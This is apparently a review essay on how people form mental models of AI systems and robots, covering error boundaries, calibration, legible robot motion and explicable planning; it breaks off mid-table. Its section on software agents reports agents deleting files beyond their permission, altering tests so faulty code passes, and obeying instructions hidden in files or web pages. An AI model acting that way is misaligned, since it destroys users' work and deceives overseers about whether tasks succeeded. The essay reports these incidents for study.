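Without help, participants were right 66% of the time, little better than the 50% expected from tossing a coin. Wang and colleagues attribute this to people assuming that the robot sees as widely as they do, but they do not report whether most of the wrong decisions overestimated what it could see. The layout of the parts fits their explanation. On average, Pepper could see two and a half of the four parts, so someone who thought it could see all of them would have been right 62.5% of the time, close to the actual rate. Other mixtures of errors could produce the same figure.

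The 95% figure for the blocks on the table is less reliable than it looks. It represents 19 of 20 people, because each participant saw only one of the two displays that reached the table. These displays also always came last, after three rounds of thinking about what Pepper could see, so practice may have helped, even though nobody told the participants whether their decisions were right. The deeper eye sockets allow a fairer comparison, because all 41 people made one decision with them and one without any display, in varying order. A manufacturer could also build them into a robot, so nobody would need a headset.

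Participants were about equally confident with every display and with none, so their confidence did not show whether they understood the robot. Four people mistook the panels between Pepper's eyes and the table for beams of vision and thought the robot could see only what was inside them. The panels had replaced one wrong mental model with another, and these four rated their confidence at 6.5 out of 7 on average, higher than that of people who went wrong without any display.

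### Predicting when an AI system will be wrong

Someone who takes advice from an AI system needs to know whether the advice is right this time, which is a narrower question than what the system will do next. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) defines her mental model as her guess about the system's error boundary, which separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. If she thinks the system is right when it is wrong, she accepts bad advice. If she thinks it is wrong when it is right, she rejects good advice, which is one form of human-machine conflict. This kind of mental model need not attribute beliefs or desires to the system. For example, a doctor can simply know that a program does badly on young patients with low blood pressure.

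Bansal and colleagues studied how people learn an error boundary with a game. Objects of different shapes, colours and sizes pass along a production line, and an AI system called Marvin labels each one as defective or not. The player can accept the label, which earns 4 cents if Marvin is right and costs 16 cents if it is wrong, or press a button that finds the correct label but earns nothing. If p is the probability that Marvin is right, accepting pays off on average when

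0.04p − 0.16(1 − p) > 0,

that is, when p is above 80%. The players had no way of judging the objects themselves, so they could earn money only by learning when Marvin fails.

Many players did learn to predict Marvin's errors. In one player's game, Marvin mislabelled all small circles. After losing money on a small red circle, the player stopped accepting Marvin's labels for small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. The player made several more mistakes before working out that colour didn't matter. Players did better when Marvin's errors followed one rule, such as "red and square", than when they followed two, and did worse when the objects had more features.

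Players also did worse when the rule was unreliable. In one version, Marvin was wrong about 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of those that didn't. The share of correct decisions stayed close to 50%, but rose towards 100% in versions where Marvin was always right about objects outside the rule. The payments may explain part of this difference. With a 15% error rate, accepting a label earned an average of only 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), so players had little reason to learn when to accept. Bansal and colleagues excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of players to remove people who were not trying. This may also have removed some who tried but couldn't find the rule, which would make learning look easier than it was.

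These results suggest that a system is easier to work with when its errors all fall in one recognisable type of case than when the same number are scattered at random, because its user can tell when to step in.

### How a better system can make the team worse

A user's knowledge of when a system makes mistakes goes out of date when the developer changes the system. *Beyond Accuracy* reports earlier work by the same group in which updating to a more accurate system made the human and the system perform worse together. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) gives the example of a doctor who has learned over a year that she can trust an AI system's advice on elderly patients.

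A hypothetical example shows how the loss comes about. Suppose a doctor sees 100 patients, 60 old and 40 young, and on her own decides correctly for 90% of each group. The earlier version of her AI system is right about all 60 old patients but only 20 of the young ones, an accuracy of 80%. She has noticed this, so she accepts its advice on the old patients and decides about the young ones herself. Together they get 60 + 36 = 96 decisions right.

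The new version is right about all 40 young patients and 50 of the 60 old ones, so its accuracy rises to 90%. All ten errors involve old patients with kidney disease. The doctor doesn't know this and carries on as before.

| Invented example | System alone | Doctor and system together |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 80 | 96 |
| New version, old mental model | 90 | 86 |
| New version, corrected mental model | 90 | 99 |

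She now accepts ten wrong recommendations and ignores the system's perfect advice on young patients, so the team gets 50 + 36 = 86 decisions right. If she knew about the kidney patients, she would decide those ten cases herself, get nine of them right and accept the advice on the other 90. The update would then improve the team's results too.

Bansal and colleagues measure an update's compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right, which in this example is 70 out of 80, or 87.5%. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* proposes that developers penalise new errors when they retrain a system, although this may make it somewhat less accurate. Developers could also tell the doctor what has changed. An update that only removed errors could not hurt her in this way, but she would keep doing work that the system could now do for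 her.

### From one answer to other abilities

The doctor's program has one task, but people use language models for thousands, so they can't learn an error boundary for each and have to generalise from a few answers. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of how people do this. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could change their estimate. The questions came from 79 sets of test tasks, in subjects from law to arithmetic.

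For most random pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one did not change people's estimates of whether it would answer the other correctly. The changes they did make were regular enough for BERT, a small language model, to learn. Someone who saw a wrong answer about chemistry would probably lower her estimate for a question about metabolism, but a right answer about a television sitcom would not affect her estimate for arithmetic. Wrong answers generally changed estimates more than right ones. If a model gets an easy question about colours wrong, people also doubt that it can do advanced chemistry, whereas a right answer does not show that it can.

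Vafa and colleagues show how sensible ways of judging a person can mislead people about a machine. For example, one model might do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable calculus. The second model correctly answers every question that the first does. But a user who sees it solve a multivariable problem will also give it single-variable problems, which it will get wrong and which she would never have given the first model. In their survey, people who saw that an unnamed model had correctly tracked the positions of players in a football match became more confident that it would solve an almost identical problem. When Vafa and colleagues gave both problems to Llama-2 70B, it solved the first and got the second wrong.

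Vafa and colleagues then compared people's expectations with the performance of eight models. For users assumed to rely on a model whenever they think it is more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 matched expectations best, scoring 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1. For users assumed to rely on a model only if they are at least 99% sure it is right, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, while the much smaller Alpaca scored 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when the stakes are high.

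The evidence for this conclusion is thin. At the 99% threshold, a wrong answer weighs 99 times as much as a right one, so the score depends almost entirely on how strongly people doubted the model on the questions it got wrong. A gap of 0.013 means they doubted GPT-4 on these questions only very slightly less than they doubted Alpaca. Also, BERT predicted the expectations used in this comparison, and only for 500 pairs of questions. A safer conclusion is that GPT-4 made fewer mistakes than the smaller models, but people were no better at predicting where it would make them. All eight models are now far behind the best ones, and people have had more than two years to get used to language models, so the figures describe the situation in 2024.

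### What models know and what users think they know

Chatbot users can also judge each answer as it arrives. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people do this and compared their judgements with the models' own confidence. A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, which can serve as a measure of its confidence, but users normally see only the text. Across the experiments, 301 participants saw questions with an answer and explanation from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o, and estimated how likely the answer was to be correct.

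Calibration is one way to score such judgements. If someone is 80% confident in each of ten answers, eight should be right. The models' confidence was much better calibrated than people's, and on multiple-choice questions people believed the models to be more accurate than they were. The study's design partly explains this overconfidence. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 got only about half of the multiple-choice questions right. Participants who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have looked overconfident even if they were right about chatbots in general.

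The other score, discrimination, depends less on such expectations. It measures how often a person trusts a randomly chosen correct answer more than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so someone who cannot tell them apart would score 50%. Participants scored 59% to 60%, while the models' own confidence scored 75% to 78%. The models' confidence therefore contained information about likely mistakes that their explanations did not convey.

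Longer explanations made people more confident without making them any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People were less confident when an answer began with "I am not sure", so Steyvers and colleagues calculated what would happen if models used such phrases only when their internal confidence was low. People's confidence would match the accuracy of the answers more closely, and they would be better at telling right answers from wrong ones. However, people's own answers to the questions did not improve, because most of them did not know the subjects well enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Experts may gain more, since a doctor who is warned that an answer is doubtful can order a test.

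Newer research points to a limit on how much a model's own confidence could help users. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews studies that use the same measure of discrimination and finds that most scores on realistic factual questions fall between 70% and 85%. At that level, a model that is wrong a quarter of the time would have to withhold more than half of its correct answers to cut its error rate to 5%, so users would find it reliable but often unhelpful.

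Asking a model beforehand whether it can do a task is not a reliable way to predict whether it will succeed. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports an experiment in which models estimated their chance of success on each of 1,140 programming tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated how many it would solve, although most were better than chance at telling the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't. The models had to estimate without reasoning step by step, because otherwise they could have solved the task first.

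### Agents that act on files and accounts

Users can check a chatbot's answer before acting on it, but a software agent, which carries out tasks on their computers or in their accounts, may have deleted a file or sent an email before they realise they misjudged it. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) examines students' use of OpenClaw, an agent that can handle files, scheduling and email, and so could send the wrong message to a professor. It argues that students' mental models of an agent with so many tools are bound to be incomplete, which makes surprises and regret more likely.

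*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) uses the term "boundary violation" for an agent doing more than the user understood she had delegated. Because the definition depends on her understanding, an agent can commit a boundary violation without breaking any technical rule. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), which examines public incidents with programming agents, finds that people rely on very different kinds of boundary. A boundary may be a written instruction that the model reads each time, a technical barrier that may not cover the folder in question, or just a habit the user has observed in the agent. Suppose a programmer has seen her agent ask for permission before each of its last twenty deletions. She expects it to ask again, but the software may not require it to.

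*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence about what goes wrong. It analyses 290 reports of problems that arose when agents worked with users' files. The model was a cause in 168 of them, and in 76 it pursued the wrong goal. Some agents deleted files that users had asked them to archive or rename. One had permission to delete only the files it had created, but it deleted all of the project's code. Others were supposed to fix faulty programs but instead changed the tests so that the programs would pass.

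In one case, an agent tried to delete a file named "~". On many command lines, a tilde on its own stands for the user's home directory, the folder that holds the user's personal files. The agent did not mark the tilde as part of a file name, so its command deleted the home directory. A user who correctly understood that the agent was trying to remove one stray file would still not have predicted this result. The intentional stance fails here because it assumes that the agent is competent. Dennett described the same kind of failure for a chess program with a flawed endgame.

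Users can also be wrong about what information an agent has. When a session gets long, the software may compress the earlier part to save space, and the user's instructions can get lost. A user who told the agent never to touch a certain folder may assume that it still has this instruction. To predict its behaviour correctly, she would have to notice that the instruction is gone, as participants in a false-belief task have to notice that the agent did not see the ball move. Her task is harder because nothing shows her that the instruction was lost. Agents may also follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a file or web page and that the user may never have seen.

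These reports do not show how often people mispredict what agents will do. Users have little reason to report a session that went as expected, and reports written afterwards are poor evidence of what someone predicted. A direct test would be to ask users, before each task, which files they expect the agent to change, and then compare their answers with a log of what it did.

### Whether experience helps

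Experience clearly helped the people who watched Pepper point at baskets and those who played with Marvin. Both groups repeatedly saw the same system face similar situations and found out immediately whether their predictions were right. Everyday users often get no such feedback. Someone who accepts a chatbot's wrong date for a battle may never learn that it was wrong, and will count the answer as another success.

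Feedback may also fail to change a mental model. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), a study of long-term users of language models, links anthropomorphism with forgiveness and argues that users can keep their mental models despite evidence that should make them reconsider how reliable the tool is. A user who blames every wrong answer on a misunderstanding will not learn what the chatbot is bad at.

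Serious failures by agents are also hard to predict if they are rare. Suppose an agent destroys something valuable in one task out of a hundred. About 60% of people who give it 50 tasks (0.99 to the power of 50) will never see this. They have good reason to expect their next task to go well, but they can't learn from their own experience which tasks are dangerous. They would have to learn that from other people's accidents or from the developer, and check whether it still applies after the next update.

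## Robot movement that shows its goal

The worker who shared a bench with a robot arm only needed to know which tray of screws it was heading for, early enough to reach for the other one. She didn't need to know what the arm could see or how often it failed. The arm's movement can show her which tray if engineers plan its paths with an observer in mind.

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties that engineers had often treated as one. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently from the movement so far.

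Handwriting shows the difference. People write their diaries in their usual handwriting, which a friend would expect to see there even if she could hardly read it. They put more effort into a note for a stranger, which makes the writing clearer but less typical of them.

Often the same movement is both predictable and clear about its goal. If there is only one cup on a table, a hand that reaches straight for it moves as people expect, and its goal is obvious. When two cups stand close together, a straight reach for one looks almost the same at first as a straight reach for the other. Swinging the hand out to the side first, away from the wrong cup, shows the goal sooner, but someone who already knew the goal would not expect the swing.

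### How an observer can work out the goal

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, put both inferences into mathematical form. They assume that people expect a robot to reach its goal efficiently, much as the infants who watched the ball expected it to take the shortest available route. A cost function C gives every path a number, which is lower for more efficient paths. The most predictable path to a goal is the one with the lowest cost. (Explicable plans apply a similar idea to whole sequences of actions.) In their examples, Dragan and Srinivasa use

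C = ½ ∫ v(t)² dt,

where v(t) is the speed at time t. If the hand has a fixed time to reach the cup and nothing is in the way, this cost is lowest when it moves in a straight line at a constant speed.

An observer would not be very surprised by a path slightly less efficient than the best one. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore assume that the probability she gives to a path is proportional to e^(−C), so it shrinks exponentially as the path's cost, C, grows.

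To get from the movement to the goal, the observer reverses this reasoning. For each possible goal, she considers how a robot with that goal would move, and then compares how well the goals explain what she has seen. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum proposed this account of how people understand each other's actions in 2009 and called it inverse planning. With Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, it leads to

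P(G | path so far) = (1/Z) × P(G) × e^(−D), where D = C(path so far) + V(Q, G) − V(S, G).

Here G is a possible goal, S is the hand's starting point and Q is its current position. P(G) is the probability the observer gave to G before the hand moved. V(Q, G) is the lowest possible cost of getting from Q to G, and V(S, G) is the same cost from S to G. Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1.

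D is the extra cost of reaching G by way of the hand's current position instead of by the best path from the start. The bigger this detour, the less likely it is that G is the goal. The formula is an approximation because it considers only the lowest-cost way of completing the movement instead of every possible way.

A legible path should make the right goal probable as early as possible. Dragan and Srinivasa score a path by

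L = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt,

where G* is the robot's actual goal and both integrals run from the start of the movement to its end at time T. The weight f(t), for example T − t, makes early moments count for more. L is therefore a weighted average of the probability that the observer gives to the right goal during the movement.

The planning software starts with the most predictable path and changes it in small steps that increase L. The hand's path gradually bends away from the wrong cup. Animators exaggerate movements for the same reason, but the robot's exaggeration followed from the formula, and Dragan and Srinivasa did not program a rule for it.

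### An example with two cups

Suppose the hand starts at (0, 0), the target cup is at (1, 9.95) and another cup is at (−1, 9.95). Both cups are 10 units away, and the observer at first thinks they are equally likely goals. For simplicity, let the cost be 5 times the path length.

If the hand moves straight towards the target, it passes through (0.3, 2.985) after 3 units. The target is then 7 units away and the other cup 7.085. For the target, the hand has made no detour. For the other cup, the detour is 3 + 7.085 − 10 = 0.085 units, which costs 0.425. The probability of the target is

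1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.425)) ≈ 0.60.

The observer has seen nearly a third of the movement and knows little more than she did at the start.

Now suppose that the hand goes to (2, 2.5) first and then straight to the target. This path is about 7% longer. At the bend, the hand has made a detour whichever cup it is heading for, but the detour would be much bigger for the other cup. The difference in cost is about 2.57, so the probability of the target is

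1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2.57)) ≈ 0.93.

On the straight path, the observer would not be this confident until the hand was about three quarters of the way to the cup, so a colleague could start her part of the task much earlier with the bent path.

The bent path makes the goal clearer, but it is less predictable. Under the same assumptions, someone who already knew the goal would consider the straight path about 36 times as probable as the bent one.

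### When exaggeration stops helping

The formula sets no limit on exaggeration. If the hand went out to (10, 2.5) before turning towards the target, its path would be more than twice as long as the straight one, and the formula would still give the target a probability above 0.999. A real observer would probably think that the robot was reaching for something else or had broken down. The formula cannot represent either possibility because it divides all the probability between the two cups. The cup that fits the path slightly better gets nearly all of the probability, even when neither fits well.

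Dragan and Srinivasa therefore proposed a limit, β, on the cost of a legible path. To choose the limit, they showed 297 people slow videos of a simulated robot, drawn as a point, moving towards one of two goals. Each person saw one of seven paths, ranging from the predictable path to one with a limit of 320, and stopped the video as soon as they knew the goal. Scores for quick, correct answers rose with β up to 40, then levelled off.

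The scores did not fall at the highest ceilings, although Dragan and Srinivasa had expected them to. But with a ceiling of 320, people either answered almost at once or waited until the end, which suggested that the middle of the movement confused them. In a second study, 90 people saw only the first half of a path. With a ceiling of 320, they were less confident about the goal than with a ceiling of 40, and more inclined to believe that the robot was heading for neither goal.

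The right ceiling will differ between robots, partly because people do not expect all of them to move efficiently in the same way. Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people for another experiment, which compared a predictable and a legible path for the point robot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human. On average, people guessed the goal correctly sooner with the legible paths, and the predictable ones matched their expectations better, but the type of path accounted for only about 2% of the variation in each measure.

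HERB was an exception, since people expected its legible path at least as much as its straight one. Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach for the object, and got five different answers. One person thought its hand was too big to go straight without knocking over the other object. Another expected it to move one joint at a time. The planner's predictable path was correct for an observer who expects straight lines, but these people had other mental models of HERB. A robot that plans its movements around an observer's expectations needs a good estimate of them.

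### Making tea with a robot

People who watch videos of a robot only have to guess its goal. *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) tested whether legible motion also helps people who work with a robot. The 18 participants prepared tea orders with a two-armed robot. For each order, the robot reached for one of four coloured cups, and the participant had to work out which one and collect the matching ingredients from colour-coded bins.

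Everyone worked with three versions of the robot, whose motion was legible, predictable or functional, and the sequence varied. Functional motion only had to reach the cup without hitting anything. Its paths came from a common type of planning software that searches at random for a route, and they could twist and turn. Each round had four orders, but the researchers were mainly interested in the third, for which the robot had to choose between two cups that were close together and far from the robot.

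The main measure was coordination time, from the start of the robot's movement until the participant named the right cup or reached for the right ingredients.

| Measure | Predictable compared with functional | Legible compared with predictable |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination time | Shorter | 33% shorter |
| Total task time | Shorter | Slightly shorter, not significant |
| Ratings of fluency, trust, safety and so on | Higher on every scale | No significant difference |
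| Choice of the fastest, easiest and preferred version | Slightly higher, not significant | Higher |

The type of motion had a large effect. The statistical models accounted for 67% of the variation in coordination time and 56% of the variation in total task time. Much of this came from functional motion, because people worked far more slowly with it than with the other two types. However, the planner produces a different functional path each time it runs, and Dragan and colleagues deliberately picked the least legible from a small set. Their result shows how much harm a misleading path can do, and an average functional path would probably do less.

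The comparison between legible and predictable motion is fairer and more relevant to the worker at the bench. With legible motion, 17 of the 18 participants recognised the intended cup sooner, and 12 preferred it overall. The benefit disappeared for the first order, where the cups were far apart and a straight reach was clear enough. In *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026) likewise call exaggerated movement redundant when there is little ambiguity, and note that it uses time and energy.

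Recognising the cup earlier did not save as much time as it could have. Videos showed that some participants started on the right ingredients, then hesitated and looked back at the robot to check. Still, 15 of the 18 finished sooner with legible than with predictable motion. If the motion made no difference, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time, so legible motion probably saved a little time, even though the researchers' comparison of averages did not detect it.

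Participants may also not have been trying to finish as fast as possible. One called out "Wait for me!" when the robot got ahead of her. *Effects of Integrated Intent Recognition and Communication on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chang, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2018) describes a cup-pouring experiment, also with 18 people. It found that participants tried to synchronise with the robot instead of working as quickly as they could. Legible motion still improved their ratings of the robot and of the teamwork.

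### Explaining the movement afterwards

Participants tended to rate the exaggerated reach as more predictable than the straight one, the opposite of what Dragan and colleagues had expected. Their ratings of how expected a movement was correlated strongly (0.91) with their ratings of how clearly it showed the goal. Some described the exaggerated reach as natural, direct or efficient, and some mistakenly said that the straight reach had at first gone towards the wrong cup. They seem to have concluded that they had expected whichever movement they found easy to work with.

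To check this, the researchers asked 16 other people online to imagine the robot's movement before watching both versions. They did not have to guess the goal, and about 70% of their choices favoured the straight reach as closer to what they had imagined. Dragan and colleagues report this as statistically significant, which it would not be with only one choice per person, so they must have counted more than one. The result is suggestive at best, but it is a good reason to ask people for their predictions before the robot moves, because what they remember expecting may depend on how well things went.

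Participants also found explanations for the functional motion, whose twists came from a random search. One thought the robot "appeared to be searching before selecting a cup", another that it "tricked me", and a third that it had a mind and an agenda of its own. A couple of people rated this version the most intelligent of the three. As Dennett described, they were revising the goals they attributed to the machine before questioning its rationality. Someone who thinks a robot is trying to trick her will watch for the next trick, although the robot has no such goal and she would do better to ignore the first part of its movement.

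### Sharing an arm and correcting it

Unlike the tea makers, who could not push the robot off course, a person using shared autonomy steers a robot arm with a joystick while software guesses which object she wants and helps her reach it. The technique is meant for people with motor impairments. If two objects lie in almost the same direction, the user cannot tell whether the software has guessed right, so she keeps steering even when she could let go. If it has guessed wrong, she may not notice until the arm turns towards the wrong object, and then she has to steer against it.

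Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, made a robot arm's help legible, so that its movement showed which object the software had guessed the person wanted. At each moment, the software compares several directions and favours those that a person would be much more likely to choose if heading for the guessed object than for the most similar alternative. In a simulation with 20 participants, the researchers stopped the movement halfway and asked which of two objects the software had guessed. Participants were right in 54% of trials with ordinary help, close to the 50% expected by chance. They were right in 96% with moderate legibility and 99% with strong legibility.

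Fifteen people then used a real robot arm. With legible help, they pushed the joystick 27% less hard on average, but the task took 12% longer, so their total effort per task fell by only about 18%. This is good evidence that people interfere less when they can see that a machine has identified their goal.

In the simulation, people found strong legibility the most intuitive, but they rated the collaboration no higher than with moderate legibility, and some thought the robot was too assertive. Designers can choose an intermediate level of legibility. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, a 2025 paper, describes software that can produce anything from ambiguous to highly legible movement.

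Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when the software is confident but wrong. Legible movement would reveal the mistake sooner, but the software takes more control when it is confident, so the user would have to push harder to correct it.

Legible motion did not help people who supervised a robot and corrected its mistakes. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 60 people watched a robot arm put coloured shapes into holes and could push it towards the right hole. Legible motion did not make them significantly better at telling whether the arm would succeed, and there was no evidence that they stepped in earlier. With only ten people in each condition, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

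The timing of the corrections suggests that people acted too late to benefit much from the early information that legible motion provides. When the motion was legible or predictable, they waited on average until the arm had covered between 84% and 96% of its path. By then, the goal is clear even from a straight reach.

The robot's record mattered more than its style of movement. One version would have succeeded in 75% of its attempts without help, and another in 25%. People needlessly corrected about 10% of the better robot's successful attempts, compared with 2% of the worse robot's. They also failed to correct 11% of the worse robot's mistakes, compared with 3% of the better robot's. Wang and colleagues suggest that people held the better robot to a higher standard and gave the worse one the benefit of the doubt. If so, high expectations caused some of the unnecessary conflict.

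### What the other person needs to know

When a person meets a robot in a corridor, she can usually see that it is heading for the other end, and a straight path there is both predictable and legible. But she doesn't know which side it will pass her on. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) compared movements that show the robot's destination with movements that show the passing side. Their 45 participants repeatedly walked towards a robot in a corridor two metres wide.

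The researchers calculated how long before the two came closest they were on course to pass with at least 0.8 metres between their centres. A longer time means the two settled earlier on how to pass.

| What the robot's movement showed | Time before the closest point |
|---|---|
| Nothing, it only avoided collisions | 0.28 s |
| Its destination | 0.08 s |
| A passing side chosen at random | 1.22 s |
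| The side the person seemed less likely to take | 1.16 s |
| The side on which the two were already starting to pass | 1.63 s |

The robot that showed its destination did no better than the one that showed nothing. Participants complained that it ignored where they were and took the path they were on. All three versions that showed a side settled the encounter about a second earlier, and people changed speed less abruptly around them. People rated only the two versions that adapted to them as more competent than the robot that showed nothing.

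Part of the advantage may come from the robots moving out of the way, since those that showed a side also did more to avoid the person, and the adaptive ones did the most. The robot that chose its side at random often picked the side that people did not normally use and still settled encounters early, which is some evidence that the signal itself helped. But it also moved out of the way more than the robot that showed nothing, so the experiment does not show exactly how much the signal contributed.

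The benefit lasted when people were distracted. Another 45 participants walked the corridor while listening to a recording and answering questions about it on a phone. The best version again settled encounters about 1.5 seconds earlier than the robot that showed nothing, but participants no longer rated the robots differently. Goyal and colleagues suggest that distracted people respond to movement at the edge of their attention without reasoning about it. If so, legible motion can prevent a standoff without improving people's mental model of the robot in any way they could report.

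A person who takes an object from a robot also needs to know how to grip it. In *Movement Information from a Robotic Effector Influences Human Performance During Object Handovers* (Keenan and Dessing, 2025), people took a peg from a robot arm in virtual reality. They performed better when they could see earlier what angle they would have to pick it up at. Smooth movement also helped, apparently more because the arm slowed gently just before the handover than because it moved like a human. A robot can therefore make itself easier to work with by turning the object early, without exaggerating its path.

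### Crowded tables

Most experiments on legible motion use two or three well-spaced objects, but kitchens and workshops contain many more. Exaggeration works by moving the robot's hand away from the wrong object, but among many objects this often moves it towards another wrong one. Dragan and Srinivasa showed that with three goals in a row, the most legible path to the middle one is the straight path.

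Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues tested this problem in *Through the Clutter* (2025) with 40 people and real robots. Participants watched part of a reach and guessed the target, either among five objects in a row or among 20 crowded together. The researchers tried two legible planners, and participants guessed much less accurately in the crowd with both. The planner that steers the hand around the other objects did better in the crowd, but neither planner came close to its results with five objects. Some of this gap is unavoidable, since a random guess is less likely to be right among 20 objects than among five.

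When a robot's motion cannot resolve the ambiguity, *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends that the robot yield or ask for clarification. Automated cars can also use explicit signals as well as movement. The tea robot could have announced the colour of the cup, which would probably have been quicker to understand than any reach. But a robot that announces every movement would soon annoy the people around it, and someone in a noisy workshop might not hear it. Movement places no extra demand on people, since the arm has to travel to the cup anyway.

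## Matching people's expectations or explaining the difference

Engineers who plan a robot arm's reach can assume that people expect a fairly direct path, but they have no such default for longer tasks. Someone who asks a robot to darken a bright room expects it to close the blinds or switch off the lights. But as Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015) point out in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, breaking the light bulbs might take the least effort for a robot that can hardly move.

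Subbarao Kambhampati, Tathagata Chakraborti, Sarath Sreedharan, Yu Zhang and their colleagues developed the planning framework behind explicable plans, which stay close to what a person expects, and model reconciliation, which corrects her expectations. Both require the robot to have its own model of the task and an estimate of the person's model of the robot. The robot can't get this estimate by watching her do the task, because she may expect a robot to do it differently.

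### Learning which actions make sense to people

An explicable plan has the lowest total of cost and weighted distance from the expected plan. The cost is easy to calculate, but the distance depends on expectations that the robot cannot observe. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimated it from people's interpretations. Someone watches the robot's actions one by one and names the task each seems to serve, such as collecting or storing something. If she can't see what an action is for, she leaves it without a label. The plan's explicability is then

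number of labelled actions ÷ number of all actions,

so a ten-step plan with two puzzling steps scores 0.8. A statistical model learns from such examples to guess how people would label new plans, and the planner favours plans with few puzzling steps.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with 13 people, who watched videos of a robot building towers from blocks. Heavy blocks took the robot more effort to lift but looked the same as light ones. The plan requiring the least effort sometimes included extra steps to avoid lifting a heavy block, and onlookers could not tell why. For each of eight problems, participants saw both the least-effort plan and an explicable one. They saw a purpose in 97.3% of the actions in the explicable plans, compared with 77.8% in the least-effort plans. They also rated the explicable plans 9.65 out of 10 for comprehensibility, compared with 6.92 for the least-effort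 plans.

The researchers had chosen problems in which the most efficient plan was likely to look odd, so the gap would be smaller in everyday use. Participants only watched and didn't have to predict the robot's next action or work around it, so the experiment shows that a planner can learn what makes sense to people, but not that this prevents conflict. Zhang and colleagues mention that a military planner could use the same method in reverse, choosing the least explicable plan to confuse an enemy.

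### Searching for the smallest explanation

A robot that keeps its own plan could explain it by listing every difference between the two models, but most of them may have nothing to do with the plan. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, instead look for the fewest corrections that make the robot's plan the best one in the person's corrected model. In symbols, if M′ is the corrected model, they require that

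cost of the robot's plan in M′ = lowest cost of any plan in M′.

Showing that the plan works would not be enough, because she could still ask why the robot didn't do something cheaper.

Their example is Fetch, a robot with an arm and a torso that it can raise and lower. It has to move a block to another place. To avoid toppling, it must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, and tucking the arm also lowers the torso. Its plan is to pick up the block, tuck its arm, drive and put the block down. The person using it doesn't know about these requirements and expects it to skip the tuck.

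Her model therefore differs from the robot's in three ways. The search starts with her model as it is, then tries each correction on its own.

| Correction to her model | The robot's plan in the corrected model |
|---|---|
| None | Works, but the tuck is a wasted step |
| Driving requires a tucked arm | Is the best plan |
| Driving requires a lowered torso | Fails, because nothing lowers the torso |
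| Tucking the arm lowers the torso | Works, but the tuck is still a wasted step |

One correction is enough, so the robot tells her that it has to tuck its arm before driving. If no single correction had worked, the search would have tried pairs, and then all three. Because it tries smaller sets first, the first set that works is the smallest.

The number of possible models doubles with each difference, so three differences give 8 models and ten give 1,024. The software has to work out the best plan again for each model it tries. In four block-stacking problems with three differences, the search took between 2 and 19 seconds. With ten differences, it took 48 seconds for the easiest problem and nearly two hours for the hardest. Chakraborti and colleagues saved some time by first trying corrections that concern actions in the robot's plan or in the plan the person expected.

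How much shorter the explanation gets depends on the task. One or two corrections out of ten were enough in problems with a simulated rover, but in some delivery problems the smallest explanation included all five differences.

The smallest explanation can also stop working when the person learns something else. If Fetch's user later finds out that driving requires a lowered torso, the plan will look wrong again, because she still doesn't know that tucking the arm lowers the torso. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a second kind of explanation, the smallest one that remains valid whatever other true facts the user learns about the robot. For Fetch, it includes both the fact that driving requires a lowered torso and the fact that tucking the arm lowers it. The longer explanation is worth giving to someone who will use the robot every day.

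Several explanations can tie for the fewest corrections. According to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), people value some of these theoretically equivalent explanations more than others, so the robot can't choose among them just by counting corrections.

### When to conform and when to explain

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* combines the two methods by adding together the cost of the plan, the cost of the explanation, and a penalty for whatever still surprises the person after the explanation. A designer can weight each one differently.

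In this invented example, all the weights are 1. A commander outside a damaged building follows a search robot's route on her map. She thinks a corridor is open, but rubble blocks it. The robot can clear the rubble for a penalty of 14, and this will look normal to her because the robot takes the route she expects. It can also take a detour for a penalty of 9, plus 7 for surprising her if it doesn't explain. A one-sentence explanation adds 1 and removes the surprise penalty.

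| Invented example | Plan | Explanation | Surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
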